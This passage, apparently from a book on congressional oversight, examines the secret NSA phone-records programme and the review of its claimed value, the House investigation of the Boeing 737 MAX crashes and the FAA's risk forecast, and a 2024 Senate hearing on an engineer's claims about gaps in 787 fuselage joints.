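Justin Amash, a Michigan Republican who was one of them, later complained that officials at these briefings answered only the exact question a member asked. Members who don't know what exists, he said, end up asking things like whether the government has a talking bear. The only experts at these briefings worked for the programme, so members lacked the opposing expert views that a novice hears in an ordinary dispute.

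Even the paper members read described the NSA's violations of the court's rules mildly, as "technical compliance problems and human implementation errors". In January 2009 the court had learned that the NSA had been checking each day's records against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935, about 11 per cent, had met the required standard of suspicion. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the NSA had broken this requirement so "frequently and systemically" that it had never worked as a safeguard. The agency explained that no single person there had a complete technical understanding of the system.

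### What Wyden could not say

Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, knew all this and objected to it, but he could not tell the public how the government had secretly interpreted the law. On 26 May 2011, the day Congress renewed Section 215 for four years, he told the Senate that when Americans found out, "they will be stunned and they will be angry".

The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in the chamber, but under Senate rules a member who reveals classified information risks censure, removal from the committee or expulsion. The rules allow the committee to vote to publish a secret, and if the president objects, the full Senate can decide. The Senate had never used this procedure to release anything over a president's objection, and Wyden was in the minority on the committee.

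Senator Ron Wyden therefore tried to get an official to acknowledge the collection publicly. On 12 March 2013 he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. Clapper said, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden's office had sent him the question a day earlier and afterwards invited him to correct his answer, but he didn't. Every member of the committee had received information that contradicted Clapper's answer, and none could say so in public.

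On 5 June the Guardian published one of the court's orders, which Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied. Clapper apologised to the committee that month for an answer he called "clearly erroneous", and nobody prosecuted him. Roark had noticed a related habit in 2006, when officials seemed to be giving ordinary words private meanings. In later testimony they counted a message as "collected" only after an analyst had pulled it from the database, a definition that a committee member can't detect by listening more closely.

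### Fifty-four plots

The government's main defence was that the surveillance worked. On 18 June 2013 Keith Alexander, Hayden's successor at the NSA, told the House Intelligence Committee that the surveillance had helped to prevent more than fifty terrorist events. Within days the figure was 54, and supporters in Congress were citing 54 disrupted plots.

That number combined cases from two programmes, one that collected phone records and another that collected the content of foreigners' communications. It also included cases of people sending money to terrorist groups. Of the 54 cases, Alexander counted 42 as plots and only 13 as having any connection with the United States. At a Senate hearing on 31 July, his deputy said that the phone records had contributed to 12 of those 13, and offered one case that came close to depending on them. Senators learned this by asking what the 54 cases were,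 which required no knowledge of databases.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board went further. It is an independent executive-branch agency with a chairman and four part-time members, as Hunton's *PCLOB Report Concludes NSA's Bulk Collection Customer Phone Records Unlawful* explains. All five members were lawyers with clearances. They read classified case material and questioned the agencies about it. They first listed the ways such a programme could be useful, from discovering an unknown plot to confirming that a foreign plot had no American side. Then, for each of the 12 cases in which the government credited the phone records, they examined what the records had added and whether the FBI already had the same information or could have got it with an ordinary order for one suspect's records.

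On 23 January 2014 the board reported that it had "not identified a single instance" in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation (quoted in beSpacific's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report*). In seven years the records had not directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. They had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He wasn't planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. Otherwise the records mostly gave investigators extra leads about people they already knew about, or reassurance that a foreign plot had no American participants.

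The board also examined the argument that the programme would have caught Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the 11 September hijackers, who had telephoned a house in Yemen from San Diego. American agencies were already watching the house, and the board concluded that they could have traced the calls without collecting everyone else's phone records. The main failure was that agencies hadn't shared what they knew. ThinThread's builders had made much the same argument for their own system, citing the same hijackers.

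The poor result is more convincing than it would be from a random sample, because the government chose the cases and had every reason to choose its best ones. Techdirt's *Federal Civil Liberties Board To Issue Scathing Condemnation Of Bulk Metadata Program* (2014) points out that a presidential task force and a federal judge had just reached similar conclusions. Their agreement adds less support than it seems to, because the board, the task force and the judge all relied largely on what the government had put forward. The judge had only the government's court filings, while the task force included a former deputy director of the CIA and had seen secret material.

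The board divided three to two on whether the programme was legal and whether it should end. The dissenters, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, had both worked at the Justice Department. They thought the majority measured value too narrowly. In their view, a tool that has never stopped a plot can still be worth having because it lets investigators rule things out quickly or may matter in a future emergency. This objection is reasonable, and the case files can't refute it because it is partly a forecast. But it is a much weaker claim than the claim of 54 disrupted plots, and Congress had never had a chance to decide whether such benefits justified collecting everyone's call records.

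Both judiciary committees took up the findings within three weeks. The board's chairman, David Medine, presented them to the House committee (Medine, *Statement of David Medine*, 2014), and the Senate committee held a hearing on 12 February (Senate Judiciary Committee, *The Report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2014). In June 2015 Congress ended bulk collection. The records would stay with the telephone companies, and the NSA would need a court's approval to get those linked to a particular suspect.

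Later evidence supports the board. In 2020 the board reported that the replacement had cost about $100 million over four years and had twice produced information that the FBI didn't already have. The same year, a federal appeals court reviewing Moalin's case held that the bulk collection had been illegal. It also said that the classified record did not support any impression officials might have given that the phone records were important to his case.

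### The case for secrecy

A public debate in Congress would have told terrorists that an agency was keeping every call record, and they could then have stopped using telephones. The intelligence committees could also point out that a court had approved this programme, unlike the earlier wiretapping. More than a dozen judges had renewed it, and the board found no bad faith or misconduct among the people who ran it. Every member of Congress had the chance to read the paper in 2010, but many never went to read it, and the committees could hardly force them to.

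Private oversight also worked sometimes. Wyden and Senator Mark Udall spent much of 2011 pressing officials for evidence that a similar programme for e-mail records was effective. The officials couldn't provide any, and the NSA closed the programme that year. The senators achieved this without a leak, with cleared staff and the patience to ask for specific cases.

The House Intelligence Committee defended the system most forcefully in its criticism of Snowden. In September 2016 its Democrats and Republicans unanimously adopted a report that called him a "serial exaggerator and fabricator" and denied that he was a whistleblower. The committee said he had removed 1.5 million documents, most of which had nothing to do with Americans' privacy and instead concerned military and intelligence programmes of interest to foreign powers. It also said he could have gone to an inspector general or the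 committee itself, and that it had found no evidence he tried.

The committee's point about the documents is serious, because someone who objects to the collection of phone records doesn't need to take military secrets to prove their case. Its personal attacks on Snowden are less reliable. The committee had not interviewed likely witnesses, to avoid disturbing a possible trial, and Barton Gellman, one of the journalists who had received Snowden's documents, disputed several of its statements about Snowden's schooling and army service.

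Snowden has often cited what happened to Drake, who had used the official channels. George Ellard, the NSA's inspector general, insisted that Snowden "could have come to me". According to Eddington, a panel of other inspectors general concluded in May 2016 that Ellard had himself retaliated against a whistleblower, and recommended his dismissal. The Pentagon kept him on. If Snowden had gone to the committee, he would have been telling members who already knew that the NSA was collecting the phone records and who had recommended renewing the law.

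In July 2013, seven weeks after the first leak, Amash proposed an amendment to cut off the money for bulk collection. The House rejected it by 217 votes to 205. Two years earlier, the House had renewed Section 215 by 250 votes to 153.

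## The House investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 to 2020

Members of Congress who investigated the Boeing 737 MAX could publish almost everything they found, unlike the members who knew about the phone records. They already knew something was wrong, because two nearly new airliners had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. They had to find out why the planes had crashed and what Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft as safe to fly, had known beforehand.

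### How a false reading put the nose down

The MAX was the latest version of an airliner from the 1960s. Its larger engines tended to raise the nose when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. If this "angle of attack" grows too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose back down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

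*The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the record of a House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure hearing, includes Boeing's slides describing how MCAS worked. MCAS tilted the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time, which took about nine seconds. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control column, but MCAS activated again if the angle-of-attack reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns, then extended it during flight tests to cover level flight near a stall.

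The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. Software that relies on one sensor cannot distinguish a steep angle from a broken sensor. Boeing's fix compares the two readings and turns MCAS off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.

The committee's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), reconstructs both crashes. On 28 October 2018 a mechanic for the Indonesian airline Lion Air fitted a reconditioned sensor to a MAX. It gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down. A third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to use two switches to cut electric power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain didn't mention the switches in the maintenance log. The next day a different crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing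 all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 another false reading set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS before the first crash. In March 2016, Boeing had asked the FAA to let it leave the system out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA had agreed.

### What the insiders said, and when

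Ed Pierson was a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton. In June 2018, four months before the Lion Air crash, he wrote to the head of the 737 programme that tired workers, late parts and jobs done out of order were making mistakes likely. He asked the company to stop the production line, but Boeing kept it running, and Pierson retired that August. After the crash he wrote to Boeing's chief executive and board, and later to federal agencies. He testified to the House committee on 11 December 2019.

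Curtis Ewbank, an engineer who had worked on the MAX's cockpit systems, complained through Boeing's internal ethics process in 2019 and wrote to the Senate Commerce Committee on 5 June 2020. He alleged that managers had rejected a safety feature called synthetic airspeed because of its cost and the pilot training it might require. The feature, which Boeing already had on the 787, estimates an aircraft's speed from other measurements so that the computer can check the sensors against it. Records and witnesses could confirm whether managers rejected it and why. But nobody can directly test whether it would have prevented the two crashes, and Ewbank conceded that it might not have.

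Michael Collins, a retired FAA engineer, testified on the same day as Pierson, but about a hazard unrelated to MCAS. He said that if an engine burst, fragments could cut the rudder cables and the pilots might lose control during take-off. Peter DeFazio, the Oregon Democrat who chaired the House committee, said that more than a dozen FAA safety experts had agreed on this and that a single manager had overruled them. The hearing record includes a February 2015 letter in which the FAA asked Boeing for "significant improvement" in protecting the rudder controls. The letter documents the engineers' objection, but it can't settle the technical question of whether the cables are safe enough.

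The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) collected these accounts and several others. Democratic staff wrote the 97-page report for the committee's chair, Maria Cantwell. It covered seven whistleblowers (Shepardson, 2021), including Joe Jacobsen and Mike Dostert, both FAA engineers, and Martin Bickeboeller, a senior engineer still at Boeing. The committee listed letters and statements from Ewbank, Dostert, Jacobsen and Richard Kucera dated between June 2020 and November 2021.

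Congress therefore heard from most of these people only after both crashes. Pierson had raised concerns earlier, but inside the company. Employees of aircraft manufacturers had less reason than airline employees to take concerns outside the company, because federal law protected aviation whistleblowers at airlines but not at manufacturers.

### Half a million pages and a few lawyers

The House committee opened its investigation within days of the second crash and finished 18 months later, in September 2020. The committee's *Boeing 737 MAX Investigation* lists five hearings between 15 May and 11 December 2019. Staff of the Democratic majority did most of the work. They sent 23 letters (12 of them requesting records), conducted two dozen formal interviews and received about 600,000 pages of documents. Whistleblowers also contacted them directly.

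Boeing supplied nearly 550,000 of those pages, but initially left out some embarrassing messages from its chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner. The FAA supplied about 42,000. It had told the committee that 592,915 of its emails mentioned MCAS or the sensors, but its parent department wouldn't say which searches it had finished. Roger Wicker, the Republican who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had the same trouble and accused the FAA of "stonewalling" (Business Traveler USA, *FAA is Pummeled at Congressional Hearing for Failure to Oversee Safety*, 2020).

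The FAA also refused to hand over a draft review of how it had certified MCAS, and let House staff read it only remotely, on the agency's website. The file's metadata showed that someone at the FAA had drafted the review in February 2019, and that it was opened and printed the day after the Ethiopian crash. The agency never finished the review.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure had lawyers among the investigators who questioned witnesses. One of them, Matt Weisman, opened its interview with the FAA's safety chief. The committee could rely on others for the engineering. Indonesian and Ethiopian crash investigators had the flight recorders. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from ten jurisdictions, found in October 2019 that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete function in its certification documents. The National Transportation Safety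 Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, had examined Boeing's assumptions about pilots. A separate board of experts from NASA, the air force and elsewhere had flown the accident scenarios in Boeing's simulator. By the time the committee reported, hardly anyone disputed what MCAS had done, so the committee's staff could concentrate on who had known about the danger.

Sam Graves, the committee's senior Republican and a professional pilot, objected that the majority had called the FAA's current leaders to testify instead of those who ran it between 2012 and 2017, when it was certifying the MAX. He had a point, since Steve Dickson, the FAA's administrator, had been in the job for four months when he testified and could say little about those years from his own experience. Graves also wanted the committee to wait for the dozen or so other reviews. Waiting would have delayed the committee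 without making its investigation unnecessary, since few of those reviews would examine the FAA's leadership as closely.

### Checking witnesses against the files

In December 2019 committee staff asked Ali Bahrami, the FAA's safety chief, whether he had talked to Boeing about the MAX between the two crashes. He said he didn't recall doing so. Boeing's files contained an email dated 24 January 2019 in which Beth Pasztor, a Boeing vice president, asked him for a few minutes because "the topic is on Lion Air". They arranged a call for 11.30 the next morning, but the committee could not establish whether it took place. The email gave investigators a date, a subject and a second person to ask, though it doesn't prove that Bahrami lied.

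A more damaging document was a November 2012 email from a Boeing engineer to two test pilots. It described a simulator session in which one of them had needed more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and had judged the result "catastrophic". In its guidance, the FAA expected pilots to react in four seconds. Boeing told the committee that it could find no record of having shared the simulator result with the FAA.

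DeFazio asked Boeing what it had learned from the crashes that it hadn't already known. Boeing replied that it had relied on "well-accepted, industry-wide assumptions" about how pilots would react, and that these were wrong. The email shows that Boeing had reason to doubt those assumptions six years before the first crash. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief engineer, said he had not known about the test until he prepared for his interview in May 2020.

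The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure slightly overstated this evidence. It argued that Boeing must have understood the test's importance because the result appears in "six separate" internal documents. But the committee's own footnote identifies them as revisions B to G of one document, so the note may just have been carried over from one revision to the next. One slow pilot also doesn't establish how often pilots are slow, so the sensible response would have been to test more of them.

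### A forecast of fifteen crashes

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA let the MAX keep flying. On 7 November 2018 it issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to stop a runaway stabiliser. FAA staff had mentioned MCAS in a draft but deleted the reference, so pilots learned the name three days later from a Boeing message to airlines.

On 3 December the FAA finished calculating the remaining risk. It used a standard procedure, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, and assumed that pilots had the directive but that Boeing never fixed the software. It estimated about 15.4 fatal crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, or about 190 deaths per crash, including an allowance of five people on the ground for every hundred aboard.

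The important input was the assumption that one crew in a hundred would fail to respond properly to a false activation. If each such failure means a crash, the FAA must have expected about 1,540 false activations:

1,540 × 0.01 = 15.4 crashes.

This is the same kind of multiplication as in the reactor study WASH-1400, with the pilots in place of the backup pump. FAA and Boeing officials defended the design on that basis, and Bahrami told the committee that "pilots are part of the system". But the result depends on how often pilots are assumed to fail. If one crew in ten failed, the same calculation would give 154 crashes.

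By December there was already some evidence against the estimate that only one crew in a hundred would fail to handle the fault. Two crews had faced it. One had crashed, and the other had needed help from a third pilot. This is a poor sample, because neither crew had received the directive and other crews might have stopped a false activation so quickly that nobody investigated it. Even so, it is hard to see how this record could justify an estimate of 99 successes in 100.

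The FAA's review board considered the calculation on 11 December. The form prepared for the meeting described the fleet's risk as "sufficiently low" for the MAX to keep flying until Boeing changed the software, which the FAA expected by July 2019. This sounds absurd beside a forecast of 15 crashes, but the arithmetic explains it. Most of those crashes lay decades ahead, in a fleet that Boeing had mostly not yet built. If 4,800 aircraft each flew for 30 years, the forecast implied

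15.4 ÷ (4,800 × 30) = 0.000107 crashes per aircraft per year.

Boeing had delivered 387 aircraft by the time of the second crash. For a fleet of that size over seven months, the expected number of crashes is

387 × 7/12 × 0.000107 = 0.024,

or about a one in forty chance of a crash before the fix. Passengers might have found that alarming too, but it is a very different number from 15. Boeing did a similar calculation in November for 560 aircraft, its estimate of the fleet before the correction.

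At the December 2019 hearing, DeFazio showed a slide with the FAA's prediction of 15 more fatal crashes and asked why the agency hadn't grounded the aircraft. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) quotes Dickson as conceding that the analysis showed an "unacceptable level of risk", but adding that the agency had begun to act on it. According to Aerospace America, Dickson defended the decision not to ground the fleet when the analysis was finished. He also told the hearing that the FAA hadn't really known the root cause of the Lion Air crash. In later written answers, the FAA acknowledged that it had known a faulty sensor had set off MCAS.

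The committee's presentation of the forecast was misleading in one respect. Its final report describes one fatal crash every two years for 30 years, which implies that all 4,800 aircraft were already flying and that no repair was planned. The period is also uncertain, since Marco News gives 45 years, or about one crash every three years.

The second crash was evidence against the FAA's analysis, although DeFazio also said it had proved the analysis "correct". At the FAA's own rate, the probability of a crash between 3 December and 10 March was about 1 per cent. If half of all crews would fail, the probability would have been about 42 per cent, which fits what happened much better. The FAA's serious mistake was to trust an untested guess about pilots, which DeFazio criticised in the same speech.

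The committee never learned which senior officials had seen the calculation. Bahrami said he wasn't familiar with its details, and in February 2019 he had described the Lion Air crash to DeFazio as a "one-off". The FAA would not provide its internal messages about the analysis. It told Fox Business that it had completed a second analysis on 12 March 2019, two days after the Ethiopian crash (*Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*). The agency grounded the MAX the next day.

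The 737 MAX had suffered roughly two fatal crashes per million flights, compared with one per ten million for the previous 737, according to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. Boeing's safety board had treated any risk greater than one in a billion per flight as a potential safety issue.

### The verdict and the replies

In September 2020 the committee's Democratic staff blamed both Boeing and the FAA. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the main factors, including pressure to keep up production, faulty assumptions and a "culture of concealment". Another factor was that Boeing pays the employees who approve parts of its designs on the FAA's behalf.

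On this last point the committee had survey data, which was better evidence than individual complaints. When Boeing surveyed these employees in November 2016, 39 per cent of respondents said they had experienced "undue pressure". However, 90 per cent felt comfortable raising such pressure with management, which the company could fairly cite in its defence. The results of the FAA's own survey in late 2019 were worse, with 49 per cent of responding aviation safety staff saying they thought the agency would not address safety concerns. Surveys can't establish that any particular design was unsafe, but they are evidence against the usual objection that a whistleblower is one disgruntled person.

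Boeing listed its reforms, including a safety committee on its board and a rule that engineers report to the chief engineer. Keith Leverkuhn, who had run the MAX programme, told staff that he still considered its development a success. Dickson accepted that the FAA needed to examine how an aircraft's systems and crew work together, instead of checking one item at a time.

Both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee largely accepted this and reasoned that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the rules must be defective. That conclusion depended on the FAA's assessment of its own work. Jacobsen, the FAA engineer, later gave the Senate a paper titled "Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances". If he was right, enforcing the existing rules would have caught at least some of the problems, and new rules alone would not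 be enough.

The finding about concealment held up well. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge and admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. In March 2022 a jury acquitted Forkner, the only individual prosecutors charged.

### What Pierson could not prove

Pierson said that the Renton factory was in chaos, and he suspected that defects from the factory had contributed to the crashes. Later events have supported the first claim. In 2020 inspectors found debris in the fuel tanks of stored MAXs, and the FAA ordered checks of the whole fleet after learning that workers polishing the engine pods had ground away protective foil. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers at Renton had left out four bolts.

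The link to the crashes remains unproven, and Boeing rejected it outright. The sensor that misled MCAS on the Lion Air flight was a replacement rebuilt by a Florida repair shop, not the one installed at the factory. The FAA later revoked that shop's certificate. Pierson answers that an aircraft less than three months old should not have needed a replacement sensor. That raises a reasonable question, but it isn't evidence of a particular defect.

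Official investigators disagree about why the sensor failed in the second crash. Ethiopia's final report, in December 2022, blamed electrical faults that dated from production, which would vindicate Pierson. The NTSB replied that the evidence pointed to an object, most likely a bird, striking the sensor. In either case, the design relied on a single sensor, so its failure could lead to a crash, and the committee could identify that flaw without resolving the dispute.

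### The law of December 2020

Three months after the House report, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act with bipartisan support. HeraldNet's *Whistleblower report* credits the whistleblowers' testimony with helping to pass the law. Cantwell says in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Releases Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) that the whistleblowers gave her committee "invaluable insight" as it drafted the law.

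Several provisions closely follow the investigators' findings. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's path without the pilot's command. Safety assessments must use realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond. The FAA, not just the manufacturer, now approves the manufacturer's employees who act on the agency's behalf, and managers who interfere with those employees face fines.

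The Act also extended whistleblower protection to the employees, contractors and suppliers of aircraft manufacturers, according to Senate report text on the International Federation of Airworthiness website. This protection was in force when another Boeing engineer took claims about the 787 to the Senate in 2024. The Act gave the FAA's whistleblower office new duties as well, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Investigation Office* (2022).

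Passing the law did not guarantee that the FAA would carry it out. A year later, Cantwell was still asking the agency to review the whistleblowers' concerns. In a letter to Dickson, the Senate Commerce Committee (2021) relayed their allegation that employees acting for the FAA had been unduly pressured to approve designs that might not comply with the rules. The FAA replied that it took all such allegations seriously, and Boeing said it encouraged its staff to speak up, according to FLYING's *Senate Committee's 737 Max Report Critical of FAA, Boeing*.

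The Act barred the FAA from certifying any further airliner without modern cockpit alerts after two years, and two versions of the MAX were going to miss the deadline. In 2013 Boeing had asked the FAA to excuse the MAX from parts of a newer rule on these alerts, arguing that more than 75,000 pilots already knew the old system. In December 2022 Congress lifted the deadline for the two versions. In return it required Boeing to fit all MAXs with a system that computes an estimate of the angle of attack as a check on the two sensors. The system closely resembled the feature that Ewbank said managers had turned down.

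## An engineer's claims about the Boeing 787 before the Senate, 2024 onward

In 2024, Sam Salehpour, a quality engineer at Boeing, told the Senate that the company was joining sections of the 787's fuselage badly and that the joints might fail years earlier than expected. No 787 had ever had a fatal crash, whereas two crashes had shown that something was wrong with the 737 MAX by the time Congress investigated it. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations therefore had to judge a slowly developing danger without any wreckage to examine.

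### How a small gap could shorten an aircraft's life

The 787's fuselage consists of five large barrels of carbon-fibre composite. Workers join two barrels by fastening splice straps across their inside edges, as FlightGlobal explained. They sand down humps near those edges by hand so that the straps lie flat. If they sand badly, a gap remains between the strap and the skin.

Gaps like this are common in aircraft assembly, and manufacturers fill them with thin pieces of material called shims. Boeing's FAA-approved specification for the 787 required a shim in any gap wider than five thousandths of an inch (0.127 millimetres), about the width of a human hair.

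To measure a gap, workers first press the parts lightly together. *Written Testimony of Sam Salehpour* (2024) gives the specified "fit-up force" as 10 pounds per foot of joint. If workers press much harder, the parts bend, the gap seems to vanish and nobody fits a shim. When they let go, the fasteners have to keep the parts from springing apart. This leaves a permanent bending stress in the joint, roughly proportional to the gap. The largest gap Salehpour cited was 0.035 inches, which would cause about seven times as much bending stress as a gap at the limit.

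A constant stress doesn't wear a joint out by itself. But cabin pressure stretches the fuselage on every flight, and the permanent stress makes each stretch more damaging. Damage from repeated loading is called fatigue. Suppose, to illustrate, that a joint's life in flights falls with the fourth power of the effective stress on it:

N = N₀ × (S₀ ÷ S)⁴

where N₀ is the life at the normal stress S₀, and N is the life at the higher stress S. Ten per cent more stress then costs the joint about a third of its life. An increase of 46 per cent would cut its life from 53,400 flights to about 11,800. The exponent is invented, but Salehpour took those two lifetimes from a Boeing researcher's presentation on what excessive force and poor shimming could do.

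### Salehpour's figures

Salehpour had worked at Boeing for 17 years. He began raising the problem with managers in 2021, and in 2022 Boeing moved him to the 777, which he called retaliation. He also made allegations about that aircraft, including that he had seen people jump on parts to make them line up.

He cited Boeing's own inspection data on 28 aircraft, which showed that up to 98.7 per cent of the gaps over the limit had no shim in two major fuselage joints, one near the nose and one towards the tail. He also reported that an inspection had found 2,546 fasteners with gaps over the limit, but he didn't say how many fasteners were checked. He believed the problem affected more than 1,000 aircraft in service. His exhibits included his own presentations, the researcher's presentation and a 2021 paper by two other Boeing quality engineers. Those two engineers had concluded that Boeing's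 inspection method did not estimate gaps properly, but they had not studied the fit-up force.

Some of his numbers needed clarifying in a follow-up interview. He said Boeing had raised the fit-up force to about 165 times the recommended level, which would be 1,650 pounds per foot. Elsewhere in the same statement, he said Boeing was using 100 pounds of force. The two figures may describe different lengths of joint or different operations, but anyone who did the multiplication could have asked him to explain the difference.

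### What Boeing conceded and what it disputed

On 15 April 2024, two days before the Senate hearing, Boeing briefed reporters at its 787 factory in South Carolina, where two of its senior engineers, Steve Chisholm and Lisa Fahl, conceded a good deal. FlightGlobal reported that gaps over the limit had existed since the first 787s, so most or all of those built until recently probably had them. Boeing had found the problem itself and stopped deliveries while it worked on a solution. Workers had to remove more than 10,000 fasteners from each of about 120 undelivered aircraft to look for gaps. They shimmed some gaps and left others where Boeing had convinced the FAA they were safe.

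Boeing described all this as a matter of "conformance" (whether an aircraft matches its approved design), not safety, and called the limit conservative. Engineers normally set limits with a margin, but a company that has delivered about a thousand aircraft outside a limit also has a financial incentive to conclude that the margin was larger than necessary.

Salehpour's figure and one of Boeing's could both be true of the same aircraft, though they seem to contradict each other. Boeing's engineers said that 99 per cent of gaps were within the limit once the fasteners had pulled the parts together (Fortune, 2024). If 100 of 10,000 gaps are too large and 99 of those have no shim, then 99 per cent of all gaps are within the limit and 99 per cent of the oversized ones are unshimmed. Boeing was also counting gaps after fastening, while Salehpour complained that force can hide a gap without removing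 the stress.

Boeing's best evidence was a fatigue test from 2010 to 2015. Engineers loaded and pressurised a full-size aircraft and a separate forward fuselage section to simulate up to 165,000 flights. Boeing's *787 Quality Information* says this was 3.75 times the design goal and reports no fatigue in the composite airframe. In other tests, engineers deliberately damaged the composite, and the damage did not spread. According to The Chronicle, they also cut a four-foot slit in a pressurised fuselage, and the tear went no further. These results make it less likely that a small flaw in the skin would tear the fuselage apart.

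Boeing also said it had found no fatigue in the composite structure of 671 in-service aircraft inspected after six years, or of eight inspected after twelve. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of these aircraft would have been well short of 11,800 flights, the shortened life in the researcher's presentation. An average 787 makes about 600 flights a year, or about 3,600 in six years and 7,200 in twelve. Salehpour also said that inspectors generally couldn't see this kind of damage.

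The busiest 787, however, had already made about 16,500 flights, and should have been in trouble if every badly shimmed joint broke at 11,800. But engineers usually set a safe life well before they expect a failure, and the figure may have applied only to the worst joints. A structural engineer would have needed the researcher's assumptions to interpret the figure.

The word "composite" also matters because the straps and fasteners Salehpour was worried about include metal parts. At the same briefing, Boeing said inspectors had found cracks in some metal parts, including one above where the wings join the fuselage (Michigan Public, 2024). That is hard to reconcile with the company's statement that checks of nearly 700 aircraft had found "zero evidence of airframe fatigue".

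Boeing also hadn't finished its analysis of the long-term effects, which Salehpour had warned about. It said that it and the FAA had found "no near-term safety of flight concern" for aircraft already in service, and that its engineers were still working out what long-term inspections those aircraft might need.

### The hearing without Boeing

The subcommittee asked Boeing's chief executive, David Calhoun, to testify on 17 April. Boeing wouldn't say whether he would attend, but said it had offered documents, testimony and technical briefings, according to Fortune (2024). He didn't appear until June. Nobody from Boeing was on the April panel, so senators had to present the company's case themselves.

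The other witnesses were Ed Pierson and Joe Jacobsen, who had both raised concerns about the MAX, and Shawn Pruchnicki, a safety specialist at Ohio State University. The subcommittee's Democratic chairman promised "fact-based, science-based testimony" in his *Opening Statement* (Blumenthal, 2024), but none of the witnesses presented himself as a specialist in structural fatigue. Jacobsen said he wasn't a structures specialist, and Salehpour said much the same, although he had taken many classes on stress.

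Ron Johnson, the senior Republican, asked the best technical question. He cited Boeing's figures for the fatigue test and the inspections and asked how to interpret them. Salehpour replied that Boeing had tested an original aircraft that had not experienced the excessive force, and should repeat the 165,000 cycles on one that had. Rev's *Boeing Whistleblowers Testify Before Senate* records the exchange. Salehpour added that Fahl had promised to have someone send him the company's data, but that he had received nothing.

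Boeing had already given reporters an answer to Salehpour's objection, saying that the test aircraft had the same gaps as the others. The test covered much of what he feared only if those gaps were as large as the worst ones in later aircraft and workers had closed them in the same way. The subcommittee could have asked Boeing for the measurements, and a company engineer could have explained them at the hearing.

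Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, suggested independent testing by the aviation research institute at Wichita State University, in his own state. He had wind tunnels in mind at first, but Salehpour pointed out that the relevant test was to pressurise and depressurise the fuselage repeatedly. Marshall said the institute could surely do that. Independent testing was probably the most useful proposal of the day, because it would have produced evidence from outside both Boeing and the FAA.

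Much of the questioning concerned how Boeing had treated Salehpour. He testified that his supervisor had threatened him and that someone had put a nail in his car tyre. He believed the nail was put there at work but admitted he had no proof. Senators were well equipped to investigate retaliation, and it could explain why more engineers hadn't come forward. But evidence of retaliation would not show that Salehpour was right about the aircraft's joints.

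Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked whether the planes were safe. Salehpour said that Boeing was increasing the "risk factors" and compared the aircraft to a building that has to be ready for an earthquake, but he didn't answer yes or no. Blumenthal praised him for phrasing the danger carefully, then compared it to Russian roulette, which has a one in six chance of death on the first pull, although Salehpour had given no probability. *Boeing defends 787, 777 against whistleblower charges* (Hamilton, 2024) reports that Salehpour still recommended grounding the whole 787 fleet for inspection.

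Salehpour and Boeing were therefore partly answering different questions. His strongest evidence was that Boeing had not followed its own procedure, which the company largely admitted for older aircraft, while Boeing's was that the fuselage could tolerate a lot of damage. Grounding the fleet would have made sense only if the gaps were dangerous. To support that claim, Salehpour had the researcher's presentation and a plausible mechanism, but no example of a joint that had failed.

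### 1.7 million pages

The subcommittee had written to Boeing and the FAA on 19 March. Johnson (2024) complained in *Opening Statement of Ranking Member Ron Johnson* that, by the hearing, Boeing had supplied few relevant records and the FAA none. The FAA was investigating Salehpour's allegations at the time. Johnson wanted the subcommittee to be ready to compel disclosure, and its chairman, acting alone, could issue a subpoena.

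By June, Boeing had handed over about 1.7 million pages, nearly three times what the House received on the MAX. In his second statement, *Opening Statement of Ranking Member Ron Johnson* (2024), Johnson dismissed most of them as raw data that didn't appear to answer the request. The FAA still hadn't provided its reviews of the 787 and 777. If the raw data included gap measurements, it might have been what a structural engineer needed, but the subcommittee's staff reported no analysis of such measurements.

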